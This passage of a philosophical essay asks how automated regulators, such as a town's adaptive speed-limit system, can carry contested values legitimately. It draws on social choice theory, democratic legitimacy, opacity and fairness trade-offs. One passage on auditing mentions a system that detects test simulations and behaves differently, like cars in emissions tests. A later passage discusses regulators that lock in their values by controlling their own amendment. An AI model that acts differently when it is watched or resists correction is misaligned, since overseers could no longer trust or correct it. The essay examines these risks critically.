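However, people agree most about the rights that give a regulator least guidance. Rights against violence, for example, have wide support, but they only rule some actions out and do not determine which goals should come first. The council cannot tell from the right to life whether 28 years of other people's travel time is too much to spend on preventing one death. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

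Agreement on broad principles for AI can also be shallower than it looks. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed widely on what these principles meant and how to implement them. The largest share of the guidelines came from companies, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented. Gabriel discusses this review and concludes that it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI.

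Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Designers would give the regulator whatever weights such people would choose. Gabriel expects them to want safe AI and, more tentatively, AI that leaves room for human control and avoids large gaps between those who gain and those who lose. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) describes Leben's proposal to program self-driving cars this way. In an unavoidable crash, the car would choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, because people would want this if they did not know whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

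The power plant example shows why this may not settle much. Someone behind the veil has a one in five chance of living in Eastside. If she mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, she will spread the plants out. If she wants to minimise her expected harm, her choice depends on how harm grows with the number of plants. If it grows with the square, her expected harm is 25 ÷ 5 = 5 with all five plants in Eastside and 1 with the plants spread out, so she spreads them. If it grows with the square root, the figures are about 0.45 and 1, so she puts all five in Eastside.

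Two people behind the veil can agree on every fact and still choose differently because one is more cautious. The residents' dispute about whether to protect the worst off or minimise total harm then becomes one about how much risk someone behind the veil would take. The agreement is also imaginary. An official or an engineer would have to carry out the thought experiment, and an Eastsider could fairly object that she had never agreed to anything.

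Gabriel's remaining route is social choice, which combines the views people actually hold. In its "aggregationist" version, an AI system collects people's preferences and responds to them in real time. A speed-limit system of this kind would adjust the limit as residents changed their minds. The stakeholder models that Hofweber and colleagues propose are similar, except that a human regulator would make the final decision.

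But a person's preferences are often inconsistent and can change with how the choice is described. Impossibility theorems, such as Arrow's, also limit what any method of combining rankings can achieve. Maximising satisfaction ignores who gets what, and it cannot settle whose preferences to include, so the council would still have to decide whether to count commuters' preferences.

In a "democratic" variant, which Gabriel prefers to keep separate, people settle the system's principles or goals through voting, discussion and civic engagement. He cites Prasad's proposal to divide an AI system's rules into tiers. People could delegate the low-level rules, but the system's basic goals and limits would need stronger endorsement. In the town, residents or their council would choose the objective, how much weight to give to lives, and the main exceptions, and the system would use these to work out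 tonight's limit.

Unlike the veil of ignorance, a vote can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which according to Gabriel makes the principle binding in a way that a good justification alone does not. This is legitimacy in the normative sense, and a regulator that fines people needs it. But Gabriel leaves open who should vote, in what forum, and whether individuals or states should have the votes.

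The democratic approach is the most promising for an automated regulator because it can produce an exact number chosen by people with the authority to choose it. People can still use the other approaches to argue their case before the vote. A resident can ask her neighbours to imagine living in Eastside, or appeal to a right they all accept. Gabriel thinks the approaches can be combined. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. Voters would therefore need a way to change the specification later.

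### Society in the loop

Rahwan, a computer scientist who was then at the MIT Media Lab, describes how the public might set, check and revise the trade-offs an AI system makes, which he calls putting "society in the loop". He starts from the engineering idea of a "human in the loop", such as a pilot who watches an autopilot and can correct it. This works partly because nobody disputes that the plane should land safely. When a system controls millions of cars or filters a country's news, people do dispute its goals, and an expert supervisor cannot settle the dispute for them. Society then also has to decide how to trade values off against each other and who should gain or lose.

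For the town's adaptive speed limit, the loop might work as follows:

1. Residents say what they want from the system, through elections, public debate, polls or surveys like Rahwan's own on the dilemmas of self-driving cars.
2. Engineers estimate the costs to everyone affected, including people outside the decision, such as pedestrians from the next town.
3. Residents and their representatives negotiate the trade-off, and engineers put the result into code.
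4. Auditors check whether the system follows it.
5. The public sees the findings and can change the trade-off or replace the people in charge.

The auditors would mainly test what the system does, because the source code of a machine-learning system reveals little about its behaviour. Suppose the council has decided that saving a life is worth 300,000 hours of travel. The system should then lower the speed limit on any road where doing so would add fewer than 300,000 hours of travel per death prevented. If it does not lower the limit on a simulated road where the figure is 250,000 hours, it is giving less weight to saving lives than the council chose. A system might detect the simulation and behave differently, as some cars have done in emissions tests, so Rahwan also wants continuous monitoring in real conditions, some of which other programs could do.

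Such checks are necessary because a trade-off inside an AI system is harder to see than one in a speed limit. As Rahwan notes, a regulator could eliminate road accidents by setting the speed limit at zero and banning cars, and people would easily see what they would lose. But a subtle design choice in a self-driving car can shift risk from passengers to pedestrians. A system that learns from experience may also drift from the trade-off its programmers intended.

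Rahwan takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that ordinary people cannot be well informed about every policy, but replies that experts can supply facts without dictating what a society should value. The road engineers would forecast deaths and delays, and the public would choose how much weight to give each. The public would not have to vote on each night's limit, because the loop is more like public feedback on legislation than supervision of each decision.

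The third step is the weak point. Rahwan writes that society "must agree" on the trade-offs, and suggests social choice methods or reasoning behind a veil of ignorance to help people negotiate. He does not say who should decide if the residents remain divided, as Waldron expects they will. This step therefore needs a vote or some other binding procedure. The loop's other steps would help voters understand what they are choosing and check later whether they got it.

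### Disagreement about procedures

People may disagree about procedures as much as they do about speed limits. Some residents may want to let commuters vote, for example, while others want only people who live beside the road to vote. If the town votes on this, someone must first decide who can take part in that vote, and so on without end. In *The Logic of Legitimacy* (2010), Christopher Zurn discusses the same regress in the founding of a democracy. A legitimate constitution would need democratic endorsement, the endorsement would need procedures, and those procedures would need endorsement too.

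Christiano (2000), in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, uses this problem to pose a dilemma for Waldron. If people can reasonably disagree about everything, they can reasonably disagree about Waldron's account of legitimacy. If some disagreement is unreasonable, then some disagreement about justice may be too, and Waldron has not refuted those who say so. The second possibility would reopen the option of building the correct values into an automated regulator and overruling people who unreasonably reject them.

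Bellamy's *Turtles all the way down?* (2016) responds to a related objection from Cormac Mac Amhlaigh. Mac Amhlaigh argues that if people disagree about procedures as well as values, those who prefer political processes to courts have no basis for their preference. By the same reasoning, nobody would have a basis for preferring a council vote to a number an engineer chose.

Waldron replies that people have to design a procedure whether or not they agree about it, and that fairness and voice are relevant to the design. Disagreement about fairness and voice does not entitle anyone to ignore them and impose a view about the speed limit. He adds that Christiano has not shown that the regress is vicious. This reply is right, but it shows only that people cannot avoid the question of procedure, not that someone who rejects the chosen procedure has to accept what it produces.

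The philosopher David Estlund argues, in a discussion of Waldron, that if an authority needed everyone's reasonable acceptance, pervasive reasonable disagreement would push Waldron's view towards anarchism. Waldron could avoid this by holding that authority can be justifiable to each person even when some have reasonable objections to it. A commuter may reasonably think that she should have had a vote and still have good reason to obey the speed limit, because the road needs one and the residents' council already has an established way of setting it, which she can try to change.

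This suggests that the regress can stop at an institution people already use. The reply is stronger if AI designers face the same disagreement as everyone else. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of a robotics roadmap for Australia, describes a project at the Australian National University founded on the claim that they do. Its members conclude that people should choose the values in AI systems by the process they use for other conflicts of value, adapting democratic institutions to the task. They also call democracy the only viable way yet developed to accommodate moral disagreement without mass oppression. That is a sweeping historical claim, but the reply does not depend on it. If the disagreement is the same, the regress is as much a problem for the council's road signs as for its software, so someone who accepts the signs cannot use the regress as a special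 objection to the software.

This reply relies on the authority of existing institutions. People who let the council put up signs have not necessarily agreed that it may slow their cars remotely because a program expects them to speed. And an AI system that operates across many countries may have no accepted institution behind it. People would then first have to settle whether individuals or states should vote, so the regress is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

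### From a vague statute to exact code

Even an undisputed vote may be too vague to determine what a regulator does. Suppose a council of five votes unanimously for an ordinance requiring "safe and efficient roads". Privately, the councillors would accept 150,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 hours of extra travel to save a life. Lowering the limit on the ten-kilometre road from 60 to 50 adds about 243,000 hours of travel per death prevented. If a programmer enters a weight of 200,000 hours per life, the limit will stay at 60, and if the weight is 300,000, it will drop to 50. A programmer could claim to be carrying out the ordinance with either number, but the council has voted for neither.

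Waldron argues that the bland wording of a bill of rights serves to get around real disagreements. Two people can be sincerely committed to free speech, for example, and disagree about whether the law may restrict racist hate speech. Vague wording lets them pass a law together without settling that question, but an automated regulator needs precise instructions.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) gives an example of how much can depend on a number that looks technical. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition system to compare members of Congress with people in arrest photographs. It reported that the system wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour, a disproportionate number. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon's researchers replied that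 the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than they recommended for such a high-risk task. A law requiring face recognition to be "safe" would not have settled which threshold to use.

A defender of automated regulation can reply that officials have always filled gaps in vague laws, often with the courts' approval. But if designers face the same moral disagreement as legislators, a programmer who chooses between 200,000 and 300,000 is making a legislator's decision without having been elected. The comparison between designers and legislators, which helped answer the regress, is therefore also a reason not to leave the choice to programmers.

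A better reply is that the council can vote on the number. If each councillor prefers figures closer to her own, the middle figure, 300,000, will beat any other by at least three votes to two. The council can then adopt it by the same procedure as the ordinance. Voting is harder when a specification has many weights and exceptions, because there may be no combination that beats every other. A trained system may also not contain a short list of weights to vote on. Councillors could instead vote on cases, such as what the system should do on an empty road at three in the morning, or when a father is driving a sick child to hospital. Auditors could then test whether the system does what the council decided.

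Elected representatives cannot examine every detail, so they would have to delegate many of them, as in Prasad's tiers. A detail that looks minor, such as the confidence threshold, may turn out to involve a major moral choice. Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent throughout a system's design, training and deployment, which would give affected people a chance to point out such choices.

Waldron's essay also suggests a model for an official check. He opposes letting courts overrule legislatures on rights, but he respects the argument for weaker powers. A British court can declare that a law raises an important question of rights, and New Zealand's attorney-general must tell parliament when a bill appears inconsistent with its Bill of Rights. In both cases the legislature still decides. A public auditor could similarly be required to report any important weight that the designers had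 to choose because the statute didn't specify it.

The report will not help if the representatives refuse to decide. The council may have chosen the words "safe and efficient roads" because it knew that a vote on a figure for what a life is worth would divide it. On the procedural view, the engineers still have no authority to choose the figure themselves. The council can keep its fixed signs, but it has not authorised a system that needs that figure to run.

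## The case against building: authority and moral ignorance

Suppose the council does vote that saving a life is worth 300,000 hours of travel, and buys a system that sets the speed limit accordingly. Some people would still say that the system should not exist. They could mean that nobody has the right to impose this figure on drivers who reject it, or that the figure may be wrong and a system that enforces it may do great harm.

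Either objection can hold without the other, although both seem to arise from disagreement about values. If everyone in the town shared the same cruel values, a system that applied them would impose nothing that residents rejected, but it would still do terrible things. If an engineer somehow discovered the true value of a life and the town rejected it, drivers could still ask who had put the engineer in charge. Moral consensus would therefore answer the objection about authority but not the one about moral error.

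### The argument from authority

The first objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may enforce rules on people without a justification that each reasonable person among them could accept.
2. Where there is no moral consensus, some reasonable people reject the automated regulator's value specification.
3. No justification for enforcing it is therefore one that they could accept.
4. So whoever enforces it wrongs them.

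The argument depends mainly on its first premise. David Estlund defends a version of it, that coercion needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He uses it to argue against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out the case for epistocracy that Estlund opposes: some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and some people are better at recognising the better ones, so a procedure is more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power.

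Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should hold power because they know more. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He compares political experts to religious believers. One faith might be true, but its followers cannot justify coercing others by appealing to a truth those others do not accept.

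The argument is mainly about legitimacy, despite its name. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and has authority if its commands can create duties. A limiter that slows a car gives the driver no command to obey, so the only question it raises is whether anyone may impose it on him.

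Some philosophers doubt the requirement itself. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund notes that David Copp calls one of its key features a stipulation and that Gerald Gaus finds the argument for it "very modest". Estlund answers that defending each step is only one way to defend the approach. People who judge governments purely by results would reject the requirement outright, but Danaher points out that they might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate.

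Even if the requirement is right, the argument needs more than a lack of consensus, which shows only that many people do not accept the specification. The requirement concerns what qualified people could accept. A man who opposes every speed limit because he enjoys driving fast adds to the disagreement, but his objection may not count. The argument therefore depends largely on who is qualified. Counting everyone would let one unreasonable person veto any law, while counting only people who share the engineer's values would leave everyone else unprotected.

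The argument also overlooks Waldron's point that people can reject a decision and still accept the council's right to make it. Estlund himself thinks his approach points towards democracy. A critic would need a stronger requirement, that everyone could accept each specification, to show that enforcing the figure of 300,000 hours wrongs a commuter who rejects it. Hardly any law meets that requirement. Disagreement about values is therefore not enough to make an automated regulator illegitimate, so the critic also has to find something wrong with the automation.

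### When nobody can follow the decision

For Danaher, the problem is opacity. He uses the word "algocracy" for government in which software collects, organises and processes the information behind decisions, and so shapes what people can do within the system. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both.

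Danaher illustrates this with the "chaotic storage" in Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free space, often next to something unrelated. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they need the software to find anything. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way if governments adopt one useful system after another.

He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just be told that it does so, though he does not expect them to understand every detail. Companies and governments often have reasons to keep these factors secret. With machine learning, even the programmers may be unable to say why a system produced a particular output. Programmers also build new systems on top of old ones, so understanding the whole system may take more time and skill than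 any citizen has.

None of this depends on people disagreeing about values. Danaher mentions that Estlund has another argument, based on reasonable suspicion of an elite, and sets it aside. A resident who hates the weight in the council's speed-limit calculation can still follow it easily, while a neural network might be impossible to follow even if the whole town agreed on its goal. But opacity makes disagreement harder to deal with, because residents have to find a weight before they can contest it.

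Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms, but he thinks they have to weigh the gains against the loss of understanding and participation. Algorithms could help understaffed tax agencies catch evaders, for example. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automated profiling might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, though Danaher warns that designers can build in the same biases.

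Danaher is more pessimistic about combining AI decisions with human oversight. Human review may be impossible if nobody can interpret the system. If experts can, citizens and courts will depend on their explanations, which brings back the problem of epistocracy. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI assistant, but expects people to depend on whoever built it and perhaps to defer to it. Language models have since made such assistants easy to provide, but a driver who asks one why the limiter slowed her car still has to trust its answer.

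### Agencies that give up their expertise

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, raise a related problem for US government agencies. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. The usual justification for letting agencies exercise some of this power is their expertise and flexibility in governing a complicated world. An agency that hands its decisions to software its officials do not understand gives up the qualities that justified its power, and Congress could just as well hire the software company itself.

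Their main example is Arkansas, which decided in 2016 to have an algorithm, instead of visiting nurses, assess how much home care disabled people needed. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and had missed errors that the plaintiffs found. This is good evidence for the worry about expertise but weak evidence about contested values, since presumably no one involved believed that losing a foot reduces a person's need for care.

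A case from Colorado bears more directly on disagreement about values. The state's benefits system applied over 900 rules that had never gone through the public process for making regulations. Among other things, it denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law. People disagree about whether drug offenders should receive food stamps, but the law had settled the matter. The software applied a different rule, which no legislator had voted for. According to Calo and Citron, programmers usually introduce such errors by accident.

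Calo and Citron caution that most of these cases came to light because someone sued, so they may be unusually bad, or there may be others like them that remain unknown. Most involve states rather than federal agencies, and courts stopped some of the systems. Officials could learn how their software works and have it built so that they can still exercise judgement, but after two decades of evidence Calo and Citron are sceptical that this will happen.

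They also reject both a general ban on automation and the abolition of the agencies. Agencies turned to software largely because legislatures had underfunded them, and many people depend on the agencies. They recommend that an agency adopt a tool only if it strengthens the qualities that justify the agency's power. The pipeline agency that wants to predict leaks might pass this test if the predictions help its inspectors use their expertise. It would probably fail if it dismissed the inspectors and could no longer tell when the predictions were wrong.

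### Are human regulators any better?

One reply is that these arguments also count against human regulators, since the trade-offs that agencies make are often just as hidden and disputed. Officials may not understand their own decisions either. Goodman-Delahunty and Sporer (2010) reviewed research on sentencing and found that the reasons judges gave did not reliably indicate what had influenced them. In one of the studies, judges deciding on bail mentioned many considerations but in practice followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

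Danaher accepts that citizens already defer to experts, but considers this a compromise they should improve on if they can. A stronger answer is that human regulation, though flawed, usually provides reasons, an author and a way to appeal, and that automation can remove all three.

An official's stated reasons are useful even when they do not describe how the official actually reached the decision. When a judge states her reasons, a higher court can test them, and the next defendant can ask her to apply them to his case. Software can produce a paragraph that looks the same, but it serves the same purpose only if an official has to defend it. On authorship, Colorado's benefits system shows how a rule can take effect when no one with the right to make it has decided on it.

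The argument about appeals is less clear. For years, the US government's No-Fly List caught thousands of innocent travellers, partly because crude software could not tell similar names apart. The government would not tell people whether they were on the list or explain why, so they had little to appeal against. But officials chose this secrecy and could have kept a handwritten list just as secret.

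Replacing officials with AI may also remove a safeguard within the government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that officials who object or demand justification protect people against hasty and tyrannical uses of power. Coglianese, by contrast, suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are, though perhaps less empathic. Both could be right, since a perfectly faithful agent would carry out harmful instructions as reliably as good ones.

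So automation can make regulation less legitimate, but it does not have to. The council could publish its weight, vote on it in public and let drivers appeal to a person.

### Putting back reasons, authorship and appeal

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes three principles that would do roughly this. He calls them integration, familiarity and contestation.

Integration means that the rules for the AI system should come from a body people already regard as entitled to make them. This could be a legislature or an agency following its usual public procedure for a public system, or an industry code supervised by a regulator for a private one. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook, a log of changes and a short statement of reasons whenever a trade-off changes. Contestation means people can take a decision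 to an impartial reviewer who has access to the system and can put things right, and their challenges can change the rules.

The town council would adopt the weight at a public meeting, and drivers could look it up. The father fined for speeding to hospital could have his fine cancelled, and if others had similar cases, the council could add an exception.

Where it is impossible to explain every output in detail, Abiri would accept published principles for the system as a whole, along with letters giving reasons for important decisions and a chance to have those decisions reviewed. Danaher would want more than the general principles. If a limiter slows a woman's car because a program predicts that she will speed, she should be able to find out that her postcode counted against her and argue that it shouldn't. A letter listing the factors might satisfy them both, but only if those factors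 really produced the prediction, which may be hard to establish with a neural network.

A deeper difficulty is that Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense. He wants people to recognise the power over them as rightful, while Estlund's requirement concerns whether that power is in fact rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* warns that theorists of automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. In a study Abiri cites, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that respondents in China regarded online censorship as more legitimate when it had an orderly legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Yet that legal form hardly gave the government a better justification for silencing people.

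Abiri knows that procedures can be just for show. He warns against appeals that never change an outcome, and he discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Such a board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

His principles can still help with the normative question. Integration can place the choice of values with people with the right to make it, familiarity can give the losers reasons they can assess, and contestation can let them correct mistakes. If the town's system meets these conditions in practice, a driver who rejects the figure of 300,000 hours has much the same complaint as one who rejects an ordinary speed sign.

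The argument from authority therefore still holds, but only against enforcing a specification that nobody with the right to choose it has chosen, that nobody can explain, or that people have no effective way to challenge. The first of these objections alone could rule out a company's AI monitor if it imposed the company's values on outsiders who had no say in them.

### The argument from moral ignorance

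The objection about moral error starts from a different place:

1. Nobody knows which values are right.
2. A powerful automated regulator with the wrong values could do enormous harm, and it might fix those values in place so that people could no longer correct them.
3. People should not take such a risk if they can wait.
4. So, for now, nobody should build powerful automated regulators.

People who argue this way are usually talking about powerful AI in general. Some call for a binding worldwide moratorium until moral philosophy has made much more progress. They point out that most AI alignment research aims to make a system do what its operator intends. This does not help if the operator intends something wrong, and may make things worse, because an obedient system carries out the operator's moral mistakes more effectively.

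The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Ignorance alone proves very little, since the council is just as ignorant when it puts up an ordinary road sign. But human regulation is usually enforced loosely enough for people to resist a bad rule, live differently and eventually persuade others that it is wrong. A perfect enforcer of the American fugitive slave laws would have caught Frederick Douglass, who escaped in 1838 and later did much to turn opinion against slavery. Moral consensus would not protect against this problem, because if nearly everyone accepts a bad value, they are more likely to build it into the regulator and less likely to notice the mistake.

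The argument is much weaker against a narrow system that people can change. Suppose the council values a life at 300,000 hours when the right figure is 200,000. Each year, lowering the limit to 50 loses 122,000 hours and prevents half a death, which is worth 100,000 hours at the right figure. The mistake is a net loss of 22,000 hours a year. If the council corrects it after two years, the total loss is 44,000 hours. If the same system controls 1,000 such roads and nobody can change it for fifty years, the total loss is 1.1 billion hours.

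More generally, if a mistake costs *e* per year in each place, affects *n* places and lasts *t* years, the total harm is

*e* × *n* × *t*

A narrow system keeps *n* small, and often *e* as well, while a reversible one keeps *t* small. But not every reversible system is safe. If the council's figure is too low instead of too high, people die who would have lived, and correcting it later does not bring them back.

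A system can also be harder to reverse than it looks. The council can use crash data to check whether its forecast was wrong, but it has no comparable data to check its weight, and residents may get used to the result. An agency that has dismissed its nurses cannot easily resume home visits. Calo and Citron reported in 2021 that New York was still using the algorithm that a court had stopped Arkansas from using. If hundreds of councils buy the same product, *n* is large even though each council has bought a narrow system.

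The third premise also has problems. Nobody has a test for when moral philosophy has made enough progress, so a temporary moratorium might never end. Waiting can also do harm, for example if people die under the town's existing limit who would have lived under a better one.

A moratorium would also coerce people who reasonably reject it, so someone who thinks that rules need everyone's acceptance could not justify enforcing one. If a fair procedure is enough to justify imposing a moratorium, it might also be enough to authorise an automated regulator. However, people can lift a moratorium that turns out to be a mistake, whereas they may be unable to undo a regulator whose values are locked in. How much this difference matters depends on how people should choose under moral risk, but it counts in favour of waiting where the danger of lock-in is real.

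That leaves a strong case against building any automated regulator that could stop people from changing its values. The clearest example is a system that controls how it is amended. Another might be an AI system that polices the training of other AI systems, because a mistake in its values could pass to its successors, including the systems people would later use to look for the mistake. The case does not apply to the town's speed-limit system, as long as the council can still switch it off and has kept the old signs.

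## Whether conflicting values can be combined in one rule

A council that can switch off its traffic system still has to decide which system to run. The five councillors could vote on the value of a life because there was a middle number, but there may be no middle position when people disagree about the rest of a value specification. Some writers on AI go further and argue that economists proved decades ago that no fair method can combine conflicting values, so nobody could build an automated regulator that serves everyone's values even if everyone cooperated.

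### A vote with no winner

Suppose the council asks residents when the system may lower the speed limit from 60 to 50 km/h: at all hours, only at night, or never. Drivers most want it never lowered, but would rather have it lowered only at night than at all hours. Light sleepers most want it lowered only at night and least want it never lowered. Parents most want it lowered at all hours, but would rather have it never lowered than lowered only at night, because they think a lower limit is pointless while their children are in bed.

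| Residents | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 30% | All hours | Never | Night |
| Drivers, 45% | Never | Night | All hours |
| Light sleepers, 25% | Night | All hours | Never |

The percentages and rankings come from Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, where the voters are people judging the outputs of an AI model. If the option with the most first choices wins (plurality), the answer is "never", with 45 per cent. An instant runoff first eliminates "night", which has the fewest first choices. Its supporters' votes pass to "all hours", which then beats "never" by 55 to 45. (Mishra's text gives the two winners the wrong way round, but his argument only needs them to differ.)

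Comparing the options in pairs does not settle the choice. "All hours" beats "never" with 55 per cent, "never" beats "night" with 75 per cent, and "night" beats "all hours" with 70 per cent. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle, so whichever plan the system adopts, most residents would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

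### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. He listed conditions that a reasonable method should meet, rather than testing methods one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form. An aggregation rule *f* takes a list of people's rankings and returns a ranking for society. The notation *x P<sub>i</sub> y* means that person *i* strictly prefers *x* to *y*, *x P y* means that society's ranking puts *x* above *y*, and *x R y* means that it puts *x* above or level with *y*.

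| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | *f* has a value for every list of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | *x R y* or *y R x*; if *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z* |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society | If *x P<sub>i</sub> y* for every *i*, then *x P y* |
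| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail | There is no *d* such that *x P<sub>d</sub> y* always implies *x P y* |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | If everyone ranks *x* and *y* alike in two lists, *f* ranks them alike in both |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the town found. A rule that always copied the mayor's ranking would meet every condition except non-dictatorship.

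Plurality fails independence. It ranks "never" above "all hours", by 45 first choices to 30. Suppose the light sleepers come to prefer "all hours" to "night". "All hours" then has 55 first choices and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about "all hours" versus "never".

### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen found a different conflict in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Most people think that some choices, such as the colour of your own walls, should be yours even if the majority dislikes the result. In Sen's terms, a person is decisive over two options if, whenever that person prefers one to the other, society must too. His condition of minimal liberalism requires at least two people to each be decisive over at least one pair of options. He proved that no rule can meet both this condition and weak Pareto for every possible set of preferences and still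 always leave an option that no other option beats.

His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. The cycle then goes like this:

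1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by weak Pareto it wins.

An automated filter that decided who could see the book would have the same problem. But Sen pointed out in a reply to critics that the clash is between three conditions (weak Pareto, liberalism and unrestricted domain), and a regulator can drop one of them. It could let each man decide whether to read the book, so that Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't. Both would have preferred the reverse, but only because each cares so much about what the other reads, and many liberals would gladly ignore that kind of preference.

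### Are only narrow systems possible?

Mishra applies both theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. He infers from Arrow's theorem that no way of combining their judgements is uniquely right, and says developers should publish the voting rule they use. He infers from Sen's theorem that no model trained democratically can respect every user's private preferences. He therefore concludes that developers can align a model only "narrowly", with the preferences of a particular group, and should expect to build a family of models instead of one for everybody.

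The advice to publish the rule is good, but the conclusion about narrow models does not follow. Arrow's theorem applies to a committee of three as much as to a country, and Sen's theorem requires only two people. Making a group smaller helps only if its members have more similar preferences.

Mishra also claims too much when he writes that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some dimension. Sen proved only that every rule fails for some set of preferences, which may not be the preferences people actually have. In Mishra's own example, two people judge statements about a political party, but the rankings he gives them lead to no contradiction, because one of the statements respects both people's rights and no other statement is better for both.

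A regulator often cannot use narrow alignment. Traffic on the same road affects both drivers and light sleepers, so separate systems for each group would mean two speed limits on the same stretch.

### The rule inside a trained system

Developers who train a model on people's comparisons are already using an aggregation rule, even if they didn't choose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard training method ranks outputs in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, Borda gives two points for each first place and one for each second. For every 100 residents, "never" gets 120 points, "night" 95 and "all hours" 85.

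The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, which may suit a regulator. But its result can depend on how many versions of an option are listed. Suppose an AI system drafts the options and includes three night limits, starting at 22:00, 22:05 and 22:10, and everyone slightly prefers the earliest. With five options, a first place is worth four points and a last place none. "Never" now gets 270 points and the 22:00 limit gets 295, so the night limit wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

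Halpern and colleagues think this problem is especially likely with language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. They describe a method that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

A trained system can violate weak Pareto, the least demanding of Arrow's conditions, which every standard voting rule satisfies. If the system has to score every answer using the same limited set of features, it may rank one answer above another even though every person it learned from preferred the other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is part of research on building conditions like weak Pareto into training. Until that works reliably, an agency that has chosen a good aggregation rule also has to check that the trained system follows it.

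### Three kinds of fairness

Values can conflict even if only one person is choosing. Suppose a parole board uses software to flag prisoners who are likely to reoffend, and wants it to treat two groups of 100 people equally. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
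| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The software flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

This is not a fault that better programming could remove. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the software flags, and *c* the share of flags that are correct. Then the share of non-reoffenders with a flag is

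*t* × (1 − *c*)/*c* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *t* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the software never makes a false alarm or never catches anyone. If the board let false alarms in group B rise to 20 per cent as well, the software would flag 16 non-reoffenders along with the 16 reoffenders, and a flag in group B would be right only half the time.

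A board that sorts prisoners by risk without software faces the same mathematical constraint, though it may never have done the calculation. Even if everyone agreed that all three kinds of fairness matter, that agreement would not tell the board which one to give up.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

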